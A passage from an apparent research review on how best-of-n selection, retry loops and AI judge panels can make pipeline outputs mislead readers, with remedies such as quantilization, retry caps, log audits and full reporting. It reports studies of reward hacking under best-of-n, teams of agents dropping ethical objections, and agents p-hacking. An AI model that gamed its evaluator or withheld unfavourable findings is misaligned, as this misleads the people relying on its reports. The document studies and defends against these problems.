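The study doesn't show how much of the gap came from dropping the objectors. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on a seven-point ethics scale, and the difference fell to 2.27 when Shen and colleagues excluded refusals. Refusals therefore accounted for about 22% of the gap. Selection's share could be smaller, because teams may have refused less for other reasons, or larger, because some of the agents whose emails went unanswered had raised concerns without refusing. A cleaner test would be to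 send the final writer every agent's last message, or a random sample of them, and measure how much the gap narrows.

The gap also depends on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap on the business proposals shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the gap on a task about treating sepsis almost vanished, but the gap on a task about recommending news articles didn't shrink. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap. The result is about harmful advice, and nobody measured what clients came to believe. It shows that a team can lose its members' objections, which is a way for a pipeline to mislead, but it doesn't show that the teams deceived anyone.

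### A pipeline that lost the question

A pipeline can also seem to make a model worse because it changes the task. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models from early 2026 on questions about bias, truthfulness, flattery and needless refusals. The models answered directly and through three kinds of pipeline, which gave 60,112 scored answers. Two of the pipelines lowered the share of safe answers by less than one percentage point. The third, map-reduce, lowered it from 75.9% to 68.6%. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, sends each to a separate model call and combines the results.

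Dividing up the work may appear to make models less truthful or more biased because the step that split the questions usually dropped the answer options. Most of the questions were multiple choice. In a sample of 150 questions, the options appeared in 75 of the inputs to the splitting step and almost never in the parts that reached the workers. The workers answered as if the question were open-ended, and the last call had to match their answers to options the workers had not received.

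Gringras then added the options back for 200 questions on bias and truthfulness. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 through map-reduce, and 186 through map-reduce with the options restored. Restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four of the five models tested, and none for Llama 4. The rest of the loss could have several causes, because restoring the options also changed the workers' prompts in other ways.

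A question's format can affect the score even when no pipeline splits the question. Gringras compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions and found that 33.7% of answers in one format didn't flatter the user, compared with 53.3% in the other. Some of that difference may come from the scoring, since a program read the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge graded the open-ended ones.

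The map-reduce pipeline didn't choose among rival candidates, so selection can't explain its lower score. But a researcher who compared only its final answers with a single model's might have blamed selection, or even a model that had begun to mislead. Shen and colleagues' comparison could be misread in a similar way, because dividing the work changed what each agent knew while the teams were also dropping objectors. Comparing the evaluator's choice with a random candidate from the same pipeline avoids this problem, because every candidate answered the same question.

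## Which ways of judging and choosing make misleading results less likely?

A language model can often solve a problem yet accept a wrong answer to it. Zhou tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on school maths questions, and it solved about 93% of them when given time to reason. Zhou then showed it wrong answers from a model trained to produce answers it would accept. Qwen3-4B accepted 71.9% of these wrong answers, even though it was told to solve each problem itself and reject anything doubtful.

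Next, Zhou required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one. The judge could still see the proposed answer, but it now accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers.

A judge that commits to its own answer first can accept a wrong answer only if it made the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here. The earlier rate of 71.9% was about ten times that limit, so the proposed answer must have influenced how the judge solved the problem, even though it was told to work independently. Hiding the proposed answer until the judge had finished also gave a false-positive rate of about 1%, and the judge still accepted 97% of right answers.

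The method helped less when judges chose among 16 programs for each problem. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the judge's approval rate and the true pass rate.

| Judge | Scores the program directly | Commits to its own solution first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.8 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.8 | 22.7 |

The smallest judge did slightly worse because most of its own solutions were wrong. A 14B judge did no better than the 8B one. The 8B judge's gap fell to zero with a single program per problem, so the remaining 22.7 points came from choosing among 16 programs. Programs are harder to compare than numbers, since two correct programs can look quite different.

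A progress report has no single right answer to match. A developer could adapt the idea by having the judge use the project's notes to list the unfinished features and estimate the release date before reading the drafts. The judge would then reject any draft that would give the manager a different impression of the project. Zhou leaves open-ended outputs to future work, so this version is untested.

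### Panels with a shared blind spot

Adding judges is a more common remedy. Zhou tried a panel of three models from different developers, and accepted an answer only if all three did. The panel still passed 55% of the wrong answers from the trained model, compared with 57% for its strictest member alone. The panel helped more with code, where nobody had trained the writer to be convincing. It passed 16% of wrong programs, while its strictest member passed 26%, but it would have passed only about 7% if the judges had made unrelated mistakes.

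Judges share mistakes because they all respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of a model's wrong answers look crude and half look plausible, and every judge accepts 10% of the crude ones and 90% of the plausible ones. Each judge alone accepts half of the wrong answers. Three judges with unrelated errors would unanimously accept only 12.5% of them, but these three unanimously accept 36.5%, because 73% of the plausible ones get past all three. Zhou proves that making wrong answers more plausible never reduces the number accepted by any voting rule in which more approvals always count in an answer's favour.

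Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel's votes are worth. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

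These figures may exaggerate the problem. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and people often disagree about such sentences, so some of the shared "errors" could be reasonable readings. A developer also needs trusted answers to find out which judge is best.

Newer models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes overlap more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs. The three averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped, since two models from different companies shared about as many errors as two of Google's Gemini models did.

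Mixing strong and weak judges made their errors less alike. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the panel's effective size doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. The accuracy of its majority vote rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, while the panel of three leading models reached 93.3%. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel was the most accurate. Independence is therefore useful, but a developer shouldn't rely on much weaker judges to get it before measuring the result on examples with known answers.

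### Tests that run the work

Software tests and language model judges miss different errors. A test runs the program, so clear comments and a confident explanation don't affect the result. A wrong program passes only if the tests don't check for its fault, as when a program generated by GenProg passed a test for sorted output by returning empty lists. A judge and a test suite are a better combination than two judges because they will probably share fewer errors.

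Tests used to choose the winner can't also give a fair estimate of its quality. A developer with 100 tests could use 50 to choose and hold out the other 50 to score the winner. That leaves fewer tests for choosing, but the winner's score on the held-out tests is a fair estimate. The estimate is no longer fair if the pipeline starts again whenever the winner fails the held-out tests, because they are then part of the evaluator that chooses the winner.

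For progress reports, the held-out check might be to have a person compare one in every twenty delivered reports with the project's notes. This would show the company whether the errors lean towards good news, though it wouldn't improve the other nineteen reports.

### Both judges, or either

A pipeline with two judges needs a rule for when they disagree. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two such rules for screening projects. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if both screeners approve it. In a polyarchy, either screener can approve it alone. If each independently approves a project with probability p, a hierarchy approves it with probability p² and a polyarchy with probability 1 − (1 − p)². The hierarchy lets through fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones, so it works best when most proposals are bad or when a bad one does great harm.

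In the retry loop described earlier, only 20% of the model's attempts are right. Each judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. With two independent judges, the results are as follows.

| Rule | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 90% | 30% | 43% | 2.4 |
| Both must accept | 81% | 9% | 69% | 4.3 |
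| Either suffices | 99% | 51% | 33% | 1.7 |

Losing good proposals matters less in an AI pipeline than in a company or a government. If the judges reject a right answer, the model can write another, so requiring both judges to approve mainly adds computing time. Letting either judge approve is worse than having one judge, even though it seems like getting a second opinion.

These differences shrink when the two judges tend to make the same errors. The next table shows what share of accepted answers are right when the judges' verdicts are correlated both among right answers and among wrong ones.

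| Rule | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must accept | 69% | 52% | 43% |
| Either suffices | 33% | 37% | 43% |

With a correlation of 0.5, close to the figure for the three leading models, the second judge provides only about a third of the benefit it would if the judges were independent.

Requiring several approvals can also make a slant worse. Suppose 80% of drafts warn that a release will slip, and each evaluator rejects half of these at random for sounding negative but accepts every draft without the warning. The share of surviving drafts that contain the warning falls to 67% after one evaluator, 50% after two, and 33% after three. The evaluators share a dislike of bad news but choose independently which drafts to reject, so each one removes more of the warnings. If all three rejected the same drafts, the share would stay at 67%. A hierarchy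 of evaluators protects readers only if at least one of them rejects drafts for leaving something out.

### Voting until enough checkers agree

Watts and Sokol designed their retry loop, which they call repeated checking with regeneration, to make outputs safer. If one checker approves an output with probability a, the chance that at least k of n do, as the loop requires, is

P(a) = Σ C(n, i) aⁱ (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

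where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i checkers from n. Let b be the share of generated outputs that are bad, and let checkers approve bad and good outputs at rates a₁ and a₂. The share of delivered outputs that are bad is then

bP(a₁) / (bP(a₁) + (1 − b)P(a₂)).

In the maths experiment, b was 62%, a₁ was 21% and a₂ was 73%. Watts and Sokol predicted that 15.5% of delivered answers would be wrong, and measured 15.6%. They report the threshold as four approvals out of six, but their formula gives 15.5% only with a threshold of three, which also fits the number of attempts the loop needed. The formula predicts that requiring four approvals instead of three would cut wrong answers to about 4% of those delivered and take about a third more attempts.

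The checkers in that experiment saw only the problem and the final answer, so neither the user's insistence on a wrong answer nor the model's reasons for giving in could sway them. A developer loses nothing by limiting what checkers see in the same way, wherever the result makes sense without the argument for it.

The loop improves on a single output as long as checkers are more likely to approve good outputs than bad ones. Watts and Sokol need two stronger assumptions to show that adding checkers drives the error rate towards zero. Checkers must sometimes vote differently on the same output, and the output with the highest approval rate of all possible outputs must be a good one. They acknowledge that nobody can guarantee the second assumption when a model has so many possible outputs.

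Adding checkers can do harm if they are more likely to approve a misleading draft than a sound one. Suppose each checker independently approves sound drafts 95% of the time, but one draft in a hundred contains an error so convincing that each checker approves that draft 99% of the time. If ten checkers must all approve a draft before it is delivered, 1.5% of delivered drafts will contain the error, and with a hundred checkers the share rises to 38%.

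Watts and Sokol estimate that their method could reach one failure in a trillion for 109 to 160 times the cost of an unchecked output. But they base this estimate on samples of 100 and 50 outputs, which would probably miss a convincing error that occurs once in a thousand. Their experiments used models that are now old, but do support the weaker claim that voting can cut errors by three quarters or more.

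### Fewer candidates

The simplest way to weaken selection is to generate fewer candidates. In the earlier example, the manager's report lacked the warning 89% of the time with ten drafts, but would lack it only 49% of the time with three. In the earlier model where half of the variation in scores came from true quality, this reduction would also lose a little under half of the improvement in quality.

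Generating more candidates can eventually lower quality as well. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an older experiment in which results got worse beyond 16 candidates. That experiment used preference labels with 25% noise, which matches how much annotators disagree in practice.

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on a simulated robot arm. A model proposed up to 75 short movements at a time, and a deliberately faulty physics simulator was used to pick one. Across 60 tasks, the robot's safe completion rate rose from 43.8% with one candidate to 47.0% with 75. With a faultless simulator, it would have risen to 49.8%. More candidates therefore helped on average, even with a poor evaluator.

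Extra candidates made results worse in some groups of tasks. In one group that involved avoiding harm to people, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. Khattar and colleagues chose these groups because they showed the problem clearly, so the groups aren't typical. The researchers also tried discarding every movement that the simulator predicted to be unsafe. With one kind of fault, the number of unsafe movements that got through still rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75, because the filter can't remove dangers that the simulator fails to predict.

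The best number of candidates depends on the evaluator. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proves that, under common conditions, true quality has at most one peak or trough as the number of candidates changes, which makes the best number easy to search for. But the search needs a sample of outputs with true quality scores. A developer without one has to guess the number, and the best number for one request may be wrong for another.

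### Letting the pipeline fail

A cap on retries lets the pipeline return no answer instead of retrying until one is accepted. When the loop has two independent judges who must both accept an answer and allows at most three attempts, 38% of requests get a right answer, 17% get a wrong one, and 45% get none. With one judge and unlimited attempts, 43% get a right answer and 57% get a wrong one. Together, the cap and the second judge reduce wrong answers by 40 per 100 requests and right answers by 5.

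The pipeline can also accept a report of failure as a valid result. In the earlier example of an impossible request, the model reported failure in 90% of attempts, and the loop rejected every such report until a wrong answer got through. If the evaluator accepts these reports, the user receives a wrong answer only 3% of the time, however many attempts the loop allows.

The drawback is that models also give up on requests they could have handled. Suppose that on a solvable request the model is right in 50% of attempts, wrong in 20%, and gives up in 30%. The evaluator accepts right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. The table shows the results with unlimited attempts.

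| When the loop stops for an admission | Impossible request: wrong answer | Solvable request: right answer | Solvable request: wrong answer | Solvable request: failure report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 88% | 12% | 0% |
| After the first | 3% | 56% | 7% | 37% |
| After the second | 6% | 76% | 10% | 14% |

Waiting for a second admission recovers most of the lost answers and still prevents nearly all of the wrong answers to impossible requests. An evaluator that checked the reasons for giving up might do better. But if a developer later trains the model on accepted outputs, accepting admissions easily could teach it to give up.

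### Choosing at random among good candidates

Instead of always delivering the output with the highest score, a pipeline can pick at random from a model's top-scoring outputs, such as the top quarter. This method is called quantilization. Jessica Taylor proposed it as a safer alternative to AI systems that maximise a score, according to *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

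Let π(y) be the probability that the model produces output y in a single call, and let α be the size of the top share. A quantilizer delivers y with probability π(y)/α if y is in the top share, and never otherwise, so no output becomes more than 1/α times as likely as it is in a single call. *Explained simply quantilizers* describes a practical approximation, which is to generate n candidates, rank them, and pick one at random from the best few.

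*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) explains the guarantee that Taylor proved. If the model's usual outputs cause an average of k harm that the score misses, the quantilizer's outputs cause at most k/α on average. No other rule that draws on the model's usual outputs offers a better guarantee when this harm can be arbitrarily large. But the guarantee requires a limit on how much the score can understate quality. Without that limit, the only safe choice is to copy the model's usual behaviour.

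*When to use quantilization* points out that quantilization also achieves the highest average score for a given limit on how much more likely any output can become. For example, a random pick from the top four of 16 candidates and an ordinary best-of-four can each make an output at most four times as likely. In the earlier table of normally distributed errors, best-of-four delivered a true quality of 0.73 and best-of-16 delivered 1.25. The random pick would deliver 0.85, which is better than best-of-four, but it needs as many candidates as best-of-16.

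Quantilization works well against rare, extreme errors. When the earlier evaluator gave absurd scores to 1% of candidates, choosing the best of 500 was hardly better than choosing at random. A random pick from the top 50 would select one of the roughly five misscored candidates only about a tenth of the time, and its expected quality would be about 1.6.

Quantilization is much less useful against a common slant than a rare one. If 20% of drafts omit the warning and the evaluator prefers those, a random pick from the top four of 16 drafts lacks the warning 72% of the time, compared with 97% for best-of-16 and 59% for best-of-four. Quantilization does worse than best-of-four because it is more efficient at getting what the evaluator rewards, which here includes the omission.

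Carey tested quantilizers that had learned from records of human play on three simple video games and control tasks. In all three, they beat systems that maximised a flawed score. They did clearly better than plain imitation of the human players in one task and somewhat worse in the other two. The experiments didn't involve language models.

A gentler version, soft best-of-n, can deliver any candidate but favours those with higher scores. It picks candidate i with probability

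exp(λsᵢ) / Σ exp(λsⱼ),

where sᵢ is the candidate's score and the sum runs over all the candidates. With λ at zero the choice is random, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. Khattar and colleagues tried this with 75 candidates per decision. For two kinds of simulator fault, the best settings raised safe completion from about 48% to between 52% and 53%. For a third kind, the gain was about one point. They chose the best of four settings using the same trials that measured the gain, so the true gains are probably smaller. A very soft setting lost most of the benefit of selecting at all.

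### Discounting uncertain scores

An evaluator's highest scores often go to unusual outputs, which it is also most likely to misjudge. A cautious pipeline can lower those scores before it chooses. *From Curiosity to Caution* replaces the score s(y) with

s(y) − λu(y),

where u(y) estimates how uncertain the score is and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate u, the researchers trained a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. When the second network predicts badly, the answer is probably unlike those it has seen, so the penalty is large.

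On school maths questions, a small Llama model's accuracy under ordinary best-of-n peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. With the penalty, accuracy at 512 was 81.1%. Choosing the most typical-looking answer, without using the reward model, gave 80.3%. On a harder set of reasoning problems with 512 candidates, accuracy was 1.7% with the reward model alone, 11.0% with the penalty, and 22.1% with typicality alone. Much of the penalty's benefit may therefore have come from relying less on a poor reward model.

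Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, build the caution into the choice itself. Their rule aims to deliver output y with probability

π(y) × max{(s(y) − t)/β, 0},

where β sets the degree of caution and t is a cut-off that makes the probabilities add up to one. Imagine five drafts with scores of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and β set to 2. The cut-off comes out at about 4.7. The top draft then has a 53% chance of delivery, the next 33%, the third 13%, and the other two none. To apply the rule, the algorithm uses one batch of candidates to estimate t. It then goes through a second batch and accepts each candidate with a probability proportional to its excess over the cut-off.

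Huang and colleagues prove that under their rule, with β fixed, extra candidates can't push expected quality below a certain level, whereas under best-of-n it can keep falling. On school maths questions, accuracy held up under their rule as the number of candidates grew, but eventually fell under best-of-n. *From Curiosity to Caution* objects that the rule is too conservative, because it holds back every unusual output, including good ones that the evaluator scored correctly. The developer also has to choose β, and the best value depends on how inaccurate the evaluator is.

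None of these rules corrects an evaluator that consistently favours good news. Its scores for cheerful reports may be stable, and such reports may be common, so there is no uncertainty to discount. The developer has to change what the evaluator rewards or rely on it less. In the progress-report example, a fact-checker that removed only false drafts would leave nine of the ten, and a random pick from those would include the warning 89% of the time. If the checker also had a list of unfinished features from the project's notes and rejected drafts that omitted them, every remaining draft would include the warning. The manager might get a less polished report, because a random pick doesn't favour the best-written draft.

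The table compares the designs. "Fewer" and "more" refer to misleading results.

| Design | Effect | Main cost or limit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge commits to its own answer first | Fewer | The judge must be able to solve the task | Strong for maths answers, weaker for code, from Zhou's tests of small models; none for reports |
| Several judges instead of one | Slightly fewer | Shared errors and tastes remain | Fairly strong: Zhou, Kohli and Hossain and colleagues all find shared errors |
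| Both judges must accept | Fewer, unless both dislike bad news | More attempts | Arithmetic; the size depends on shared errors |
| Either judge can accept | More | Saves attempts | Arithmetic |
| Repeated checking with regeneration | Fewer, if no bad output is the checkers' favourite | Several times the computing cost | Two small experiments with old models by Watts and Sokol |
| Executable tests | Fewer false results | Miss whatever they don't test | Strong for code; rarely possible for reports |
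| Fewer candidates | Less slant and overstatement | Lower average quality | Strong in theory; mixed in Khattar and colleagues' robot tasks |
| Retry cap, with failure reports accepted | Fewer | Some solvable requests go unanswered | Arithmetic, and older programming experiments for the cap |
| Random pick from the top share | Far fewer rare faults; little effect on a common slant | Lower quality than best-of-n when errors are mild | Proof, and mixed results in Carey's games |
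| Discounting uncertain scores | Fewer errors with many candidates; no effect on a consistent taste | May hold back good but unusual outputs | Proofs, and tests on reasoning problems by Huang and colleagues and in *From Curiosity to Caution* |
| Check for omissions, then pick at random | Fewer | Less polished outputs | Worked example only |

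## Is a reader still misled if the selection is known?

A reader who knows that a pipeline delivers only its best-scoring output can take the selection into account. How much the reader needs to know depends on whether the pipeline chose among different outputs or among different scores for the same output.

### Sixteen drafts, or one draft scored sixteen times

In the earlier model, a draft's quality and the evaluator's error are independent, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A pipeline writes 16 different drafts, scores each once, and delivers the winner with its score, which averages 2.50. A reader who knows how noisy the scores are will halve the winner's score. This gives 1.25 on average, which matches the winner's true average quality.

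This reader doesn't need to know that there were 16 drafts. Drafts that score 2.50 have an average quality of 1.25, whether each was the highest scorer of 16 or the only one written, because the other drafts' scores give no information about the error in the top draft's score.

Now suppose there is only one draft, with a true quality of zero. The pipeline scores it 16 times, perhaps with 16 calls to an AI judge, and shows only the best score, which averages 1.77. The reader who halves it gets 0.88, which is too high. A reader who knows the score is the best of 16 can first subtract 1.77, the average of the highest of 16 errors, and then halve the result, which gives an estimate close to zero on average.

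Halving is enough for 16 different drafts because a high score partly reflects a better draft. When the pipeline scores one draft repeatedly, the scores differ only in their errors, so every extra score raises the number the reader sees without improving the draft.

The next table shows how well a reader can judge a single draft, averaged over drafts of all qualities. The typical error is the root mean square error, which includes both bias and random error.

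| What the reader has | Average overestimate | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 0 | 1.00 |
| One score, not selected | 0 | 0.71 |
| Best of 16 scores, mistaken for a single score | 0.88 | 1.05 |
| Best of 16 scores, with the number known | 0 | 0.48 |
| All 16 scores | 0 | 0.24 |

A reader who mistakes the best of 16 scores for an ordinary score does slightly worse than a reader with no score at all. But a reader who knows it is the best of 16 learns more from it than from one unselected score, because the highest of 16 errors varies less than a single error.

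Ratings shopping is a case of repeated scoring, since an issuer collects several ratings of one asset. Running many analyses of the same data to estimate one effect is another. Best-of-n over different drafts is the easier case, but the reader still has to know the average quality of the drafts and the noise in the scores. A manager who has only seen winning reports can't easily learn either.

Halving also requires a score, but the manager with the progress report had only text. Suppose half of the company's releases are on schedule, and drafts about those never contain a warning. Drafts about late releases omit the warning 20% of the time. If the pipeline writes one draft and it contains no warning, the manager should be 83% confident that the release is on schedule. If the pipeline writes ten drafts and delivers one without a warning whenever it can, the manager who receives such a draft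 should be only 53% confident.

A manager who started at 50% and knows how the pipeline works will therefore not be misled, but will learn almost nothing from the report. Knowing about the selection can keep readers from forming a false belief, but it doesn't give them the facts in the discarded drafts.

### Why silence should be suspicious

In separate 1981 economics papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why sellers might reveal even unflattering facts without being forced to. Suppose ten sellers have products of quality 1 to 10. Each can prove its product's quality or stay silent, but can't fake the proof.

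If buyers assumed that a silent seller's product was average, at 5.5, every seller with a 6 or better would gain by proving it. Buyers would then realise that the remaining silent sellers have products of quality 1 to 5, with an average of 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 would prove their quality too. The seller with a 3 would follow, then the one with a 2. Only the seller with a 1 would stay silent, and buyers would infer the product's quality from that silence.

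By the same logic, a company that delivers its model's first draft should want to tell its customers so, to distinguish itself from a company that delivers the best of a hundred. Customers could then assume that any company that didn't say how many drafts it chose from had chosen from many.

The argument depends on several conditions, and AI pipelines can violate all of them. Disclosure has to be cheap. If proof cost each seller as much as one point of quality is worth, the process would stop with three sellers still silent. Claims also have to be verifiable, but any company can say that it made only one attempt.

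The reader has to know that there is something to disclose. The manager didn't know about the other nine drafts, so nothing seemed to be missing. The sender also has to know what it is hiding, and a company whose pipeline deletes rejected drafts may never have read them.

Skreta and Veldkamp also point out that the earlier models give a seller only one piece of information to reveal or hide, which rules out shopping for a good rating. Investors who see one good rating have less reason to wonder whether the issuer is hiding others.

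Finally, readers have to be sceptical. If they treat a silent seller as average, sellers with below-average products can safely say nothing.

### Do people allow for what they can't see?

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory in a laboratory game. A sender chose whether to disclose private information to a receiver, who then had to act. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers weren't sceptical enough about withheld information. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. On the economics site VoxEU, an article about the experiment urges policymakers to help customers "understand the sound of silence".

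People make a similar mistake with advertisements. *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements* (Koehler and Mercer, 2009) found that companies advertise their better investment funds, whose median performance rank was between the 79th and 100th percentile. Luck alone could produce such a rank, since the best of ten funds with random ranks would on average beat about 91% of the market.

In one experiment, both novice investors and financial professionals treated the advertised funds as typical unless the advertisement made the selection obvious. In another, a simple cue about the full set of funds corrected the mistake when the company was large and well known. People who reasoned better about statistics also did better. Koehler and Mercer conclude that people understand selection but tend not to think about the funds they haven't seen.

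Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tested this more closely. Participants estimated the average of six numbers that a computer had drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on the side they had guessed, adding numbers from the other side only if needed to make three. Participants knew this rule and had to pass a quiz on it before starting.

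In one task, the numbers were 150, 110, 150, 110, 50 and 90. Participants who guessed "above" saw only the first four, which average 130. They could work out that both hidden numbers were below 100 and so would be 70 on average, which makes the best estimate 110. A control group, which saw a 70 in place of each hidden number, gave an average estimate of 109.8. The group that had to work out the hidden values gave an average of 119.4, about halfway between the right answer and the average of the visible numbers.

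Across all eight tasks, the selection moved estimates by 40% to 60% of the distance between those two points. But few people corrected partway. Among participants who answered consistently, 87% corrected either fully or not at all. Mistakes lowered the selected group's expected earnings from the estimates to €6.33, compared with €10.32 for the control group.

Enke also ran a version without selection, in which the computer hid four of eight numbers at random. The best estimate was then halfway between the average of the visible numbers and 100, the same correction as halving a winning draft's score. Participants neglected the hidden numbers about as often as before, so people may fail to make even this easier correction, which doesn't require knowing how many drafts there were.

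The arithmetic doesn't seem to be the main difficulty. In other versions, every relevant hidden number was a 70, so correcting for it was equally easy. People still neglected the hidden numbers more when the visible ones were awkward, such as 104 and 148, or when there were more of them to average. A short on-screen reminder to consider the hidden numbers roughly halved the neglect. Feedback on six earlier tasks didn't help, which suggests the feedback in Jin and colleagues' game worked because there was more of it or because its lesson was clearer.

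These participants had learned the selection rule a few minutes earlier and still forgot to apply it. A company that explains best-of-n in its documentation shouldn't expect users to remember the explanation when they read a report. A note beside the report, such as "chosen from ten drafts for showing progress", would probably work better, but Enke's result suggests that even a good reminder leaves much of the bias.

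Skilled selection can make selection neglect worse. In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) found strong evidence of selection neglect in an investment game where people learned from others' outcomes, and the bias was larger when those others were more sophisticated. Better investors avoid more of the bad projects, so an observer who sees only the projects they chose gets a more favorable impression of projects in general.

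None of these experiments used AI-written reports, which people may trust more or less than human-written ones. The experiment on readers' beliefs proposed earlier could test this by giving a third group the selected report and a note on how the pipeline selected it. If the note works, this group's estimates should be less biased than those of readers who get the report alone.

### Giving an auditor the logs

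Readers don't have to make the correction themselves if somebody else can check what the pipeline discarded. Luo and colleagues tested how much an auditor gains from seeing an automated research system's records. Their auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, with instructions for detecting four faults. One was choosing results by their test scores, which the paper calls post-hoc selection. For each fault they assembled 200 projects, half of which had that fault. The auditor judged each project once from the paper alone and once from the paper plus the system's logs and code.

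| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all four faults | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| False alarms, all four faults | 44.3% | 30.0% |
| Accuracy, post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Cases of post-hoc selection caught | 32% | 67% |
| False alarms, post-hoc selection | 25% | 27% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the auditor could learn almost nothing from the papers. A paper that reports one good result looks much the same whether the system ran one experiment or fifty. With the logs, the auditor could compare the reported result with all the others.

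But the logs didn't reduce false alarms about selection. If ten of every hundred submitted papers contained post-hoc selection, the auditor would catch about seven of them and wrongly flag about 24 of the other ninety, so fewer than a quarter of the flagged papers would actually contain it. The auditor is accurate enough to help decide which papers a person should examine, but not to justify rejecting any. A newer model might do better.

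Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with AI-generated papers. But authors' logs may contain confidential data, and reviewers would have much more to examine. For some faults, such as leaking test data into training, the researchers had to plant examples by editing the code and logs, and real cases may be subtler.

An auditor also can't detect selection that happened outside the log. If somebody runs the whole research system five times and submits the best paper with its complete log, that log won't include the other four runs.

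For a company's weekly reports, the auditor could compare the delivered report with the discarded drafts and list any important facts it lacks. In the manager's case, the auditor would find a warning in eight of the nine discarded drafts. This should be easier than judging a whole research project, though Luo and colleagues didn't test it.

### Stating the number of attempts

The easiest remedy is to state how many outputs or scores the pipeline chose from, since the program can count them automatically. For one draft scored 16 times, a reader who knows how to use this number can remove the whole bias. In research, a reader who knows that an agent ran 20 tests can multiply its lowest p-value by 20, a standard and rather strict correction. A p-value of 0.01 then becomes 0.2, which is weak evidence.

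The count can be misleading if the attempts are similar. Suppose half the variance in the 16 scoring errors comes from a quirk of the judge that affects every score of that draft equally. The best score for a draft of quality zero will then average only 1.25, so a reader who subtracts the full 1.77 will underrate the draft by about 0.5 on average.

It's also hard to say what counts as an attempt. A pipeline may produce three drafts, revise one five times with feedback, and choose among several versions of its summary. An agent may drop an analysis halfway because the early results look poor. Developers could choose a definition that keeps the count low, and a reader who gets only the final number can't check it.

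The number alone also doesn't show what the evaluator preferred. "Best of ten" sounds like a recommendation and may make a manager trust the report more. To interpret the missing warning, the manager needs to know what the score rewarded.

### Reporting every run

A pipeline can avoid hiding anything by reporting the whole spread of its results. For the manager, it could add one sentence saying that eight of the ten drafts warned of a delay. This would correct the false impression without requiring any statistics.

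Research has a more formal version, called multiverse reporting, in which researchers carry out many reasonable analyses of one question and publish all the results. Bertran and colleagues illustrate the need for this with a study in which 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine didn't. A reader who saw only one team's report could have reached either conclusion, but reading all 29 would show that most analyses found bias and that the result depended on the method.

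Organising dozens of human teams takes months or years, but AI agents can produce hundreds of analyses cheaply. Bertran and colleagues argue that AI-generated analyses should come with the full spread of results and the exact prompts. They also suggest using agents to test published studies. As a demonstration, they gave agents the documented method of one of the 29 teams and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, so the team's undocumented choices mattered little.

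The prompts matter because they can shift the whole spread of results, as they did when Bertran and colleagues told agents to look for supporting evidence. A company could run a hundred analyses under a slanted prompt, truthfully report all of them, and still mislead readers.

Someone also has to decide which analyses are reasonable enough to include. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) object that researchers can choose their robustness checks selectively too, and that agreement among hand-picked analyses puts no limit on the error across all the others. Agents may also share blind spots, so a narrow spread of results doesn't prove the answer is right.

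Reporting everything takes some computing, but mainly it takes the reader's attention. Few managers want to read ten drafts every week. If another model condenses them into a paragraph, it has to choose what to mention, and the selection problem can return. This would be less likely if the summary gave each draft's answers to a fixed list of questions, such as how many features work and when the release is due.

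### Preregistering for the next model

Preregistration removes the opportunity to select by results. Researchers publicly record their hypothesis, measurements and method of analysis before collecting any data, so they can't choose whichever analysis gives the best result.

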